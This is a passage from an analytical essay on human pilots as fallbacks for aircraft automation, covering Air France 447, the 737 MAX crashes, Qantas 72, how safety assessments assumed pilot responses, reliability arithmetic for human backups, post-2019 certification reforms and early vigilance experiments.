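There is better evidence that he later thought the aircraft was flying too fast, in which case raising the nose would have been a sensible way to slow down. He reduced power shortly before the second stall warning. Just as the captain returned, he said he had the impression that they had speed, set the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Several cues could have misled him. The aircraft was shaking, and pilots learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall. As the probes cleared, the rise in the speed reading also caused an arrow on his display to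 show that the aircraft was accelerating.

But when the second stall warning began, he had also set full power, which would make an overspeed worse. Pilots learned to set full power and raise the nose to about 12 degrees if the warning sounded just after takeoff, when the engines have power to spare. The BEA concluded that he was responding to two opposite problems, a stall and an overspeed, at once.

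It is also unclear whether either copilot noticed the stall warning. Investigators cited laboratory studies in which people missed alarms when they had a heavy visual workload. The copilots may also have heard the warning and disbelieved it, as other crews had after losing their airspeed readings. Under normal law, they would have been right to think the aircraft could not stall. One of them had read out the change to alternate law within seconds, but that does not show that either man had thought about what it meant.

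The BEA asked whether another crew would have behaved in the same way. It thought any crew would have been surprised, and found that crews in similar incidents had also failed to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure and had doubted the stall warning. Yet those crews kept control of their aircraft. The persistent pull on the sidestick, which stalled the aircraft, is therefore the part of the accident that the general explanations cover least well.

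### No practice at high altitude

Airliners cruise on autopilot, so pilots get almost no experience of flying them by hand at high altitude. Neither copilot had received training to make up for this, and neither had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

Both pilots had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but in an exercise set shortly after takeoff, and they knew the fault was coming. The aircraft stayed in normal law and no fault messages appeared, so they had to notice that the speed did not fit the nose angle and engine power. On flight 447, the same fault made the aircraft roll and set off a string of messages and several sounds. Air France's rules for using the procedure did not help either, because pilots were to carry out its first steps from memory if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, which crews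 generally took to mean a risk of hitting the ground.

The copilots' stall training had similar gaps. They had practised responding to a stall warning at low altitude, when they first qualified on a smaller Airbus, and refresher courses did not repeat the exercise. The margin is much thinner in cruise, where the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the warning. No simulator could have reproduced a full stall realistically, because manufacturers had no flight data for one.

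An Airbus training manual stated that the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes, but a fault could remove those protections in mid-flight. This was an especially direct case of the missing practice Bainbridge had warned about, because the protections were the stated reason for leaving out the training.

Air France also knew from a 2006 internal review that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly and that pilots could struggle to understand system failures. The airline changed its training and procedures in response, but the gap at high altitude remained.

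More practice would probably have made the first pull on the stick gentler, and a pilot who understood how quickly a climb uses up speed at that altitude would have had a strong reason to descend. It is harder to say whether practice would have ended the later pulling, because the reason for it is unknown.

### Two verdicts

Air France and Airbus both knew before the crash that ice crystals could block the probes. Air France began reporting losses of airspeed readings to Airbus in July 2008 and asked for a solution. Airbus first replied that a newer probe, developed to cope with heavy rain, was unlikely to do much better in ice crystals. In April 2009, after the manufacturer had tested the newer probe, Airbus reported that it seemed significantly better. Air France decided to fit it to all its A330s and A340s. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, but the aircraft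 used for flight 447 still had the old probes.

In November 2008 the airline had also sent its pilots a note about the incidents, but the note did not repeat the procedure for unreliable airspeed. European regulators assumed that trained crews would handle a probe failure, so they classed it as no worse than "major" and did not make the new probes compulsory.

The criminal case took much longer than the investigation. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but Air France and Airbus then went on trial for involuntary manslaughter, and a Paris court acquitted both in 2023. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court found that the companies had made mistakes, but that there was no proof these had caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but then appealed against the acquittal.

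After an eight-week trial in late 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus on 21 May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* reports that prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. Lawyers for the families argued that both companies knew about the problem with the probes, but that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain" in which the pilots acted. She called the crash a disaster waiting to happen, and said the companies could have avoided it if each had fully understood how serious the failure was.

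Air France and Airbus have always denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Airbus (2026) said on the day of the verdict that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law. Air France did not react immediately. French lawyers had predicted that further appeals could take years.

To convict a company of manslaughter, a criminal court must find that it was negligent and that its negligence caused the deaths. Fault alone is not enough, so the 2023 court could find mistakes and still acquit. The BEA, by contrast, does not apportion blame. Its explanation includes ice crystals, which are nobody's fault, as well as the pilots' inputs, their training and the missing message.

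The two courts seem to have disagreed mainly about whether the pilots' errors were separate from the companies' failings or partly a result of them. If the errors were separate, it is hard to prove that the failings caused the deaths. The appeal court took the view that poor training and poor follow-up had made the errors more likely, so the errors were part of how the failings led to the deaths. This view suits a system with a human fallback, because Airbus and Air France were relying on crews to handle a loss of airspeed readings and so had reason to find out whether crews could do it.

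But "solely and entirely responsible" is a legal conclusion and would be a poor explanation of what caused the crash. In the BEA's simulation, the aircraft stayed close to its original height when nobody pulled the nose up, and investigators never established why the pilot kept pulling. The appeal court could convict without establishing the reason, but anyone estimating how often another crew would fail in the same way needs to know it.

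## Incidents that crews recovered

The evidence from flight 447 and the two 737 MAX crashes has a selection bias because it comes from accident reports, which leave out the crews who coped.

The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a story from the Second World War. Allied analysts mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from missions and assumed that the most damaged areas needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour should go where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

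If nine crews in ten cope with a fault and the tenth crashes, accident reports cover only the tenth. A reader of those reports may blame the crash on something the pilots did that was just as common on flights that landed safely.

### Losses of airspeed readings

Air France crews reported nine losses of airspeed readings between May 2008 and March 2009, and recorded flight data later showed six more that crews had not reported. All 15 flights ended safely. Including flight 447, the airline had one crash in 16 known events.

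That is a very rough estimate of the conditional failure probability. With so few events, the true figure could plausibly be below 1 percent or as high as 30 percent. Ending the count at the crash and leaving out any undiscovered events both make the estimate too high.

The BEA studied 13 cases of lost or abnormal airspeed readings on cruising A330s and A340s, four from Air France and nine from four other airlines. It chose cases for which it had both crew reports and recorded data. In every case, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. Nine crews got a stall warning. The longest continuous loss of valid readings was three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with about a minute on flight 447. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

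Investigators found no sign that any of these crews had used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, or even the first steps that pilots were supposed to know from memory.

| Step in the procedure | Evidence that crews did not take it |
|---|---|
| Switch off the flight directors | The guidance bars came back on the displays |
| Disconnect the autothrust and set the power by hand | In most cases, power stayed locked for tens of seconds or the autothrust stayed on |
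| Set a nose angle of 5 degrees | No crew tried to |

Crews recovered in all 13 incidents, but none both recognised the fault and applied the procedure, as the planned safeguard required. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. They were safe because they held the nose near its cruising angle or lowered it until the readings recovered. The A330's tendency to stay near its height when left alone also helped.

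These flights also show that failing to use the procedure cannot by itself explain the loss of flight 447, although using it would very probably have prevented the crash.

The BEA also compared accounts from 17 crews in similar events, two of which were among the 13. Some crews said that with so many warnings it was hard to choose a procedure. Others thought the procedure's title referred to doubtful airspeeds, and they were certain theirs were wrong.

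Some of the 13 crews may also have been lucky. Seven re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and two of those crews did so when two speed readings agreed but were both false. The BEA warned that an autopilot using such readings could move the controls in ways that did not suit the aircraft's real speed.

The incident most like flight 447 happened on 12 November 2003, when ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. It was not among the 13 because investigators had no crew report for it. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose eventually reached 13 degrees up, and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes. The pilot of flight 447 was therefore not alone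 in pulling up at first, but unlike the TAM pilots, he did not reverse the pull when the stall warning sounded.

### The Lion Air flight the night before

On the evening of 28 October 2018, another Lion Air crew had the same false sensor reading while flying the aircraft that would crash the next morning. According to the NTSB, the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and MCAS began trimming the nose down once the flaps were up. The crew reversed several of these movements with the thumb switches before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, but when he restored it, the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

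Restoring the power was a useful test because it showed that the fault was in the automatic trim. The crew of Ethiopian flight 302 probably restored the power too, shortly before their final dive. Holbrook and colleagues warn against judging an action by how the flight ended. Abandoning a takeoff, for example, can be safer or more dangerous than continuing, depending on the circumstances.

The Lion Air crew had help from an off-duty third pilot travelling in the cockpit. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that this pilot told them to cut power to the trim motor. The NTSB's summary does not mention a third pilot and describes the crew as noticing the movement themselves. In either case, an extra person with no flying duties could watch for a pattern a busy crew might miss.

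The crew also gained time by correcting the trim while they looked for the cause. Once they used the cutout switches, the stabilizer stopped moving by itself, and they could deal with the other warnings. They said they had completed three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. The pilots of flight 610 countered MCAS in much the same way for about six minutes but never used the cutout switches.

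After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel. The NTSB's account of that conversation does not include the stick shaker, the stabilizer or the cutout switches. Indonesian investigators later listed the lack of log entries about the stick shaker and the runaway-stabilizer procedure as a contributing factor in the crash. The next crew took off without knowing that the first crew had found a remedy that worked on that aircraft.

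### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard when its flight control computers pushed the nose down because of false data. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes the incident in *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011).

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, and the captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated. Nothing else suggested that the aircraft was close to a stall or flying too fast, so he used the first officer's display and the standby instruments. He asked the second officer to call back the first officer, who had just left for a rest break.

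During that call, about two minutes after the first spikes, the aircraft suddenly pitched down. When one angle-of-attack reading differed from the others, the aircraft's computers normally ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but could fail when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers responded as if the nose were dangerously high.

The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, and he stopped the descent after losing 690 feet in 23 seconds. The sudden movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the aircraft pitched down again, more mildly, and lost about 400 feet, according to the agency's *Preliminary Factual Report, In-flight upset, Qantas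 Airbus A330*. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The ATSB judged the Flight 72 crew's responses timely and appropriate. The crew could not have prevented the first dive, because none of the messages they received suggested a flight control problem. But the first false command lasted less than two seconds, and the captain regained control only when the computers began responding to his stick again. MCAS's false commands kept returning until a crew cut its power. Flight 72 is therefore good evidence that a crew can recover after a brief false command, but weak evidence that a crew can overcome a persistent one.

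The captain was right to doubt his stall warnings. He could compare his display with a reliable one, and he was flying in clear weather in the middle of the day. Experience of false warnings can help a crew in that situation, but it can mislead a crew whose warnings are real, as the stall warnings on flight 447 were.

### Attempts to count saves

A joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry used data from trained observers on 9,155 airline flights worldwide to estimate how often pilots deal with problems on ordinary flights (PARC/CAST, 2013). Crews had to manage a threat from an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights.

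The group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. Investigators had identified malfunctions as a factor in 15 percent of the accidents, while malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the major incidents. The group defined a major incident as an event that did not become an accident, so the difference does not show that pilots are especially good at handling malfunctions. The group warned that its figures for accidents and incidents did not represent how often such events happen.

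The observers' data come from ordinary flights, which avoids that problem. But the 20 percent figure does not show how serious the malfunctions were, or what would have happened if the pilots had done nothing. Crews may also behave more carefully with an observer present.

Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away if the aircraft is not properly stabilised during the approach. In the same observed flights, 97 percent of unstabilised approaches still ended in a safe landing, although about a tenth of all these approaches exceeded some limit, for example by landing slightly long. Only 3 percent of crews climbed away, and nearly all of them exceeded a limit while doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

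In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), the NASA psychologist Jon Holbrook used the 20 percent figure in what he called a thought experiment. He combined it with Boeing's worldwide count of 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents from 2007 to 2016. He also used an estimate that human error plays a part in 80 percent of accidents, the top of a published range of 70 to 80 percent.

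| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48.8 million | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195.2 million | 78 |

The first column splits the flights that ended without an accident into 20 and 80 percent, and the second splits the accidents into 80 and 20 percent. Holbrook argued that anyone who studies only errors and failures ignores nearly all of what people contribute to safety. His calculation credits pilots with all 48.8 million safe flights that had a malfunction, even if the aircraft would have landed safely without any special action, so the figure is not a count of rescues. Holbrook and colleagues later described the 20 percent as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", which is stronger than PARC/CAST's description of a threat.

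On these figures, pilots prevented more accidents than human error caused if more than about one in 157,000 malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, which seems very likely. If the rate were one in 10,000, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, compared with the 310 attributed to human error. The calculation could understate pilots' contribution because it leaves out how they deal with bad weather and other people's mistakes. But it cannot show whether an aircraft designed to fly without pilots would be safer, because such an aircraft would handle malfunctions differently.

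Better counts would require records that hardly anyone keeps. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers and found that people saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they seldom reported it. Existing reporting systems also have far more detailed categories for errors than for recoveries.

Even an accurate count would average easy cases with hard ones. If all 388 accidents had begun with a malfunction, Holbrook's figures would still imply only about one accident for every 126,000 flights with a malfunction. One in 16 of Air France's known losses of airspeed readings led to a crash. That rate is extremely uncertain, but the gap is so large that pilots' success with ordinary malfunctions is a poor guide to what happens when the automation fails suddenly and gives misleading information.

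## How safety assessments counted on the human

Long before these accidents, Boeing and Airbus had to judge how crews would cope with such failures. Regulators expect a manufacturer to identify how each system can fail and decide how serious the effects would be, an exercise called a functional hazard assessment. The more serious the effects, the rarer the manufacturer has to make the failure.

Under the usual guidance, a "major" failure condition, which adds to crew workload or reduces safety margins, may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" condition and about once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. A catastrophic condition must also not result from any single fault, however rare.

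Manufacturers classify a failure's severity after allowing for what the crew will do. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody responded can be classed as major rather than catastrophic if pilots can be expected to deal with it. The assessment then depends on the pilots' reliability, but nobody has to state that reliability as a number.

A safety assessment that counts on the crew can require them to be extremely reliable. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew mishandles it. To keep losses to one in a billion hours, crews could mishandle no more than one in 10,000 of these failures. Testing a few pilots in a simulator could not establish an error rate that low.

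### Boeing's assumptions about MCAS

Boeing told the NTSB that it had based its assessment of MCAS on FAA guidance. Its assumptions included these four:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, for example by retrimming.
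- Crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The third assumption came almost word for word from the FAA's guide to flight testing, which assumed that pilots would take "immediate action" and that high control forces would therefore not last long.

On this basis, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if the software moved the stabilizer as far as it could. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and its classification stayed the same. Had Boeing classed the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have used a design that let one faulty sensor activate MCAS.

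In the simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing was testing the pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause, and did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no warning that the airspeed or altitude readings disagreed.

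The tests therefore examined how pilots respond when the stabilizer moves and everything else is normal. But safety depended on how they respond when a sensor has failed, which on the MAX also set off other alarms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew's response.

At least one simulator result should have raised doubts about classifying an unwanted MCAS activation as a major failure. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to one and found the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing's documents gave about four seconds as a typical response time. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. It is a single result from before MCAS was extended to low speeds,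 but it suggests that six more seconds of delay could turn a major failure into a catastrophic one.

### Where the four seconds came from

In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, examined how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, summarised the panel's findings on response times in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

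FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a fault, allowing at least one second to recognise it and then one to three seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight. Test pilots know the fault is coming, and the delay is meant to make them behave a little more like ordinary pilots. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. Manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they used only if it was shorter than one second.

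The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. It did find FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. These studies make it hard to defend four seconds as a safe assumption for all pilots, though they do not give a better figure for the MAX, because private pilots have less training than airline crews.

### Lost airspeed on the A330

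Airbus also classified a sudden fall in airspeed readings as major. According to the BEA, Airbus relied on experience in service and on the principle that crews would train in the procedure. European regulators relied on that training too, and on crews' basic handling skills.

Nobody had the job of checking that pilots had practised what the safety assessments assumed they had. When a European board evaluated A330 training in 2004, it found no need for specific training in the aircraft's failure conditions. The certification process did not consider the exercises that airlines were likely to run. Safety assessors could therefore assume that pilots had practised, even though other people decided what the training covered.

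Experience in service did little to correct the assumption. Between February 2005 and March 2009, Airbus learned of 16 incidents on A330s and A340s in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes. Each time, it concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it did not change the failure's classification. But that classification also depended on how the crew responded, and the BEA later found no sign that the crews it studied had used the procedure.

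Airbus also did not have to notify EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, of an incident it had classed as major. Between November 2005 and September 2008, EASA learned of no new cases on these aircraft. Then French officials forwarded a letter from a small airline, Air Caraïbes, which had lost speed readings on two A330s and decided to replace the probes. In December 2008, Airbus presented 17 cases to EASA, nine of them from that year, and could not explain the increase. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA confirmed the major class and asked Airbus for a yearly report.

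If lost airspeed had been as frequent as the major class allows, the acceptable rate for crews losing the aircraft would have been one in 10,000 events. Air France lost one aircraft in 16 known events. The sample is tiny, but even the low end of the plausible range for the loss rate, about 0.2 percent, is more than ten times the acceptable rate.

After the crash, the BEA wrote that the accident had not borne out the assumptions about crew behaviour behind the "major" classification. It described the wider safety model as in "common failure mode". Under that model, the crew must first control the flight path, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The same people do both, so a poor start on the first task can undermine the second, though an assessor might treat them as separate defences. On flight 447, the failure to control the flight path also made the situation harder to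 understand, and the crew never reached the procedure that would have helped.

### The arithmetic of a backup

The basic equation for a machine with a human fallback is:

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails, given that the machine has failed)

The conditional failure probability is the chance that the person fails when the machine has already failed. Suppose the machine fails once in 10,000 uses and assessors assume the person will then fail once in 100 times. Both would fail together once in a million uses. If the person actually fails half the time when the machine has failed, both fail once in 20,000 uses, or fifty times as often.

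Nuclear engineers had a way to adjust for this by 1983. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for the US nuclear regulator, describes a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst starts with a task's base error rate, *N*, and judges how strongly the task depends on the one before it. A formula then gives the chance of an error on the task after an error on the previous one. The last column of this table applies the result to the machine that fails once in 10,000 uses.

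| Dependence | Formula | Result for a base rate of 0.01 | Machine and person both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | About 0.06 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | About 0.15 | 1 in 66,000 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | About 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even low dependence makes the person about six times as likely to fail. The formulas also set a minimum probability of failure, which is 0.05 for low dependence, however small *N* is. Halving a person's ordinary error rate therefore barely improves the backup, and an engineer would do better to weaken the dependence.

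Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for successive human tasks, such as one technician setting a valve and another checking it. Applying them to a person backing up a machine is an analogy. The levels also rest on expert judgement, so the table cannot establish that a pilot's true figure is 0.06 or 0.5. But it shows how much a safety claim can depend on the choice of level, which many assessments never make openly.

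### The independence test in chemical plants

Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often something could start an accident, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so a layer must meet certain conditions to be counted.

The standard text, *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, requires each layer to be independent of the event that started the trouble and of every other layer. When the layer is an operator responding to an alarm, this requirement applies to everything from sensor to valve. An alarm earns no credit if it relies on the gauge whose failure started the trouble. This test is stricter than the rule that the responding operator must not have caused the problem. The usual credit is again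 a factor of ten, for a simple, well-documented action that the operator has at least ten minutes to take.

In a safety assessment, the pilots in these accidents would have done badly on the time available to act, since the crew of Ethiopian flight 302 were already late after 40 seconds. They might have done well on equipment. A pilot can see the 737's trim wheel turning whatever the angle-of-attack sensor reads. On flight 447, the displays of nose angle and engine power, the two settings in the procedure, did not depend on the frozen probes. In both cases, an analyst could have traced a path from a working instrument to the right action that did not rely on the failed sensors. Those sensors did their damage by setting off other signals, some of them false, that competed for the crew's attention. A test that checks only whether the person has one independent source of information will miss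 this.

### Cases that are hard for both

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled what happens when the same cases are hard for both the machine and the person. Their example was breast cancer screening, in which software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a person decides whether the patient needs more tests. The danger depends on how many of the cancers that are hard for the software to find are also hard for people to find.

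Let *m* be the chance that the machine fails on a particular case and *h* the chance that the person does. Suppose the two fail independently on any given case. Across all cases, the chance that both fail is still not the product of their averages:

P(both fail) = average *m* × average *h* + covariance of *m* and *h*

The covariance is positive if cases that are harder for the machine tend to be harder for the person too, and negative if they tend to be easier for the person. In this invented example, half the cases are type A and half are type B. The machine fails on 1 percent of type A and 9 percent of type B, an average of 5 percent.

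| Person's failures on type A | Person's failures on type B | Person's average | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 2% | 18% | 10% | 0.82% |
| 18% | 2% | 10% | 0.18% |

All three people have the same average, but the third is more than four times as good a backup as the second. An employer who compared only those two people's overall records would have no reason to prefer either.

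The model can also allow for the machine's influence on the person. Someone who looks at an X-ray with no marks on it may search less carefully than someone who has no software. Call this extra chance of failure *d*. It is the amount by which the machine's failure makes the person worse on that same case, because it misleads, distracts or falsely reassures them. The equation becomes:

P(both fail) = average *m* × average *h* + covariance of *m* and *h* + average of (*m* × *d*)

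If *d* were 20 percentage points on every case in the example, the last term would add one percentage point, which is more than the other two terms combined, even for the second person.

### A better car and a worse driver

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) accounted for changes in the safety driver over time. It treated a test car and its driver as one system. The rate of failures that reach the public includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver does not correct. As the car improves, its failure rate falls. But a driver with less to do becomes less attentive, so the share of uncorrected failures rises, and not necessarily in proportion.

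Some invented figures show what can follow.

| The car needs correcting once every | The driver misses | A failure goes uncorrected once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 100 miles | 1 in 50 | 5,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 4 | 4,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 200,000 miles |

Between the first row and the third, the streets become two and a half times more dangerous even though the car becomes a hundred times better. The trend has to reverse eventually, because once drivers miss every failure, any further improvement in the car makes the streets safer. The most dangerous period may come in the middle, when the car is good enough that drivers pay less attention but still needs them to step in.

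Koopman and Osyk argued that a developer should have to show that its drivers stay alert, that they can manage the failures they meet, and that the car's pattern of failures suits human supervision. The last requirement is unusual because it makes the car's reliability part of the case about the driver. Their model lacks a measured curve for real safety drivers, so a developer cannot tell which row it is in.

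Each of the three ways to lose independence therefore affects a different term in the equation.

| How independence is lost | Term that grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's fault misleads the person or hides the problem | Average of (*m* × *d*) | The false sensor reading that moved the MAX's stabilizer also set off misleading warnings |
| The same cases are hard for both | Covariance of *m* and *h* | A pedestrian in dark clothes, away from a crosswalk at night |
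| Long reliable service makes the person a worse backup | Average *h* | Airline pilots with almost no practice at flying by hand in cruise |

An assessor who multiplies the machine's failure rate by a person's ordinary error rate leaves out the equation's second and third terms. The first term may be correct on the day of the assessment but can grow afterwards.

### Reform since 2019

The FAA already knew about the weakness in the assessments. In 2002, its joint study with industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. In September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations, and Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash repeated all of them.

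| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to act |
| A-19-13 and A-19-14 | Develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, then write them into the rules |
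| A-19-15 and A-19-16 | Set design standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent problem, then require such systems |

The FAA said at the time that it would review all seven, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. NTSB chairman Sumwalt told senators in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019) that his agency was concerned about more than one aircraft, because manufacturers were still using the same process for new designs.

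Progress has been clearest on the MAX, where Boeing changed the software, the procedures and the training before the aircraft returned to service. Even there, the evidence about pilots drew criticism. After whistleblowers came forward, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee investigated and found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Such a test is of little use if the pilots know what response the manufacturer wants.

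Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, as the Senate Commerce Committee records. Several of its provisions deal with the human fallback:

- Section 115 tells the FAA to write rules under which a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an existing airliner must assess its effects on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times.
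- Section 116 requires new airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to deal with first.
- Section 119 orders an expert review of assumptions about pilots' responses, and bars the FAA from certifying an airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times.
- Section 128 requires manufacturers to evaluate new airliners with airline pilots of varying experience.

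Two of these provisions are weaker than they appear. The ban in section 119 takes effect only after the FAA issues the regulations that follow from the expert review. Congress also relaxed section 116 in December 2022, exempting aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for approval before the law took effect. The exemption covered two more versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

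The law also made manufacturers disclose more to the FAA. The disclosures listed in the FAA's *N 8110.120* include any poor handling that meets the rules only with added software, a description that seems to fit MCAS. In 2024 the FAA adopted *System Safety Assessments*, a general rule that standardises the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls.

More specific help with assumptions about pilots has come from Europe and from industry. In 2022 EASA issued a memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments. FlightGlobal reported when the agency proposed it that the memorandum sets out a structured way to check what designers expect crews to do, including how they recognise and diagnose a failure. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* also proposed changes to the agency's guidance on system safety and cockpit equipment.

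GAMA concluded in a 2023 report that no guidance yet explained how to validate assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment. It urged manufacturers to develop a method and to measure realistic response times that account for surprise. In December 2024, GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* published a method for predicting crew errors, and in December 2025 it published a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests. A joint European and American standards group has been preparing a report on human considerations in hazard assessments, which EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* lists as a draft due for publication on 30 June 2026.

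These documents partly provide the methods described in A-19-13, but A-19-14 was a recommendation that the FAA put such methods into its own rules and guidance. The list in FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, last updated in September 2025, has no title about validating pilot-response assumptions. The list may be out of date, since it still includes the old version of the FAA's system safety guidance. Even so, seven years after the recommendations, manufacturers seem to have more advice on testing their assumptions than firm obligations to test them.

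Most of these reforms concern the assessment a manufacturer makes before an aircraft enters service. Manufacturers can test pilots with the right combination of alarms and use ordinary pilots instead of test pilots, but they cannot show how those pilots will perform after ten uneventful years. A special committee on certification came closer to addressing this in January 2020, when it recommended that airlines receive the assumptions behind each safety assessment and that their experience be used to check those assumptions. The FAA replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards. Under the committee's proposal, Air France would have known that the classification of lost airspeed as "major" depended on its training, and Airbus would have had a reason to ask whether crews were using the procedure.

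## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable machines

Koopman and Osyk had no measurements of how much less attention a safety driver pays as the car improves. Psychologists have studied parts of this question in laboratories since the 1940s, first with people watching for rare signals and later with people watching automation that sometimes failed.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Workload Transition*, a National Academies book, reports that the observers missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

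Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, used a blank dial with a single pointer that moved one small step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. The watch lasted two hours, with 12 double steps at irregular intervals in each half hour. People caught about 84 percent of them in the first half hour and 74 percent in the second, after which detection fell only slightly further, to about 72 percent. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching. Mackworth largely prevented it by letting people rest every other half hour, or by telling them straight away whether they had caught each double step.

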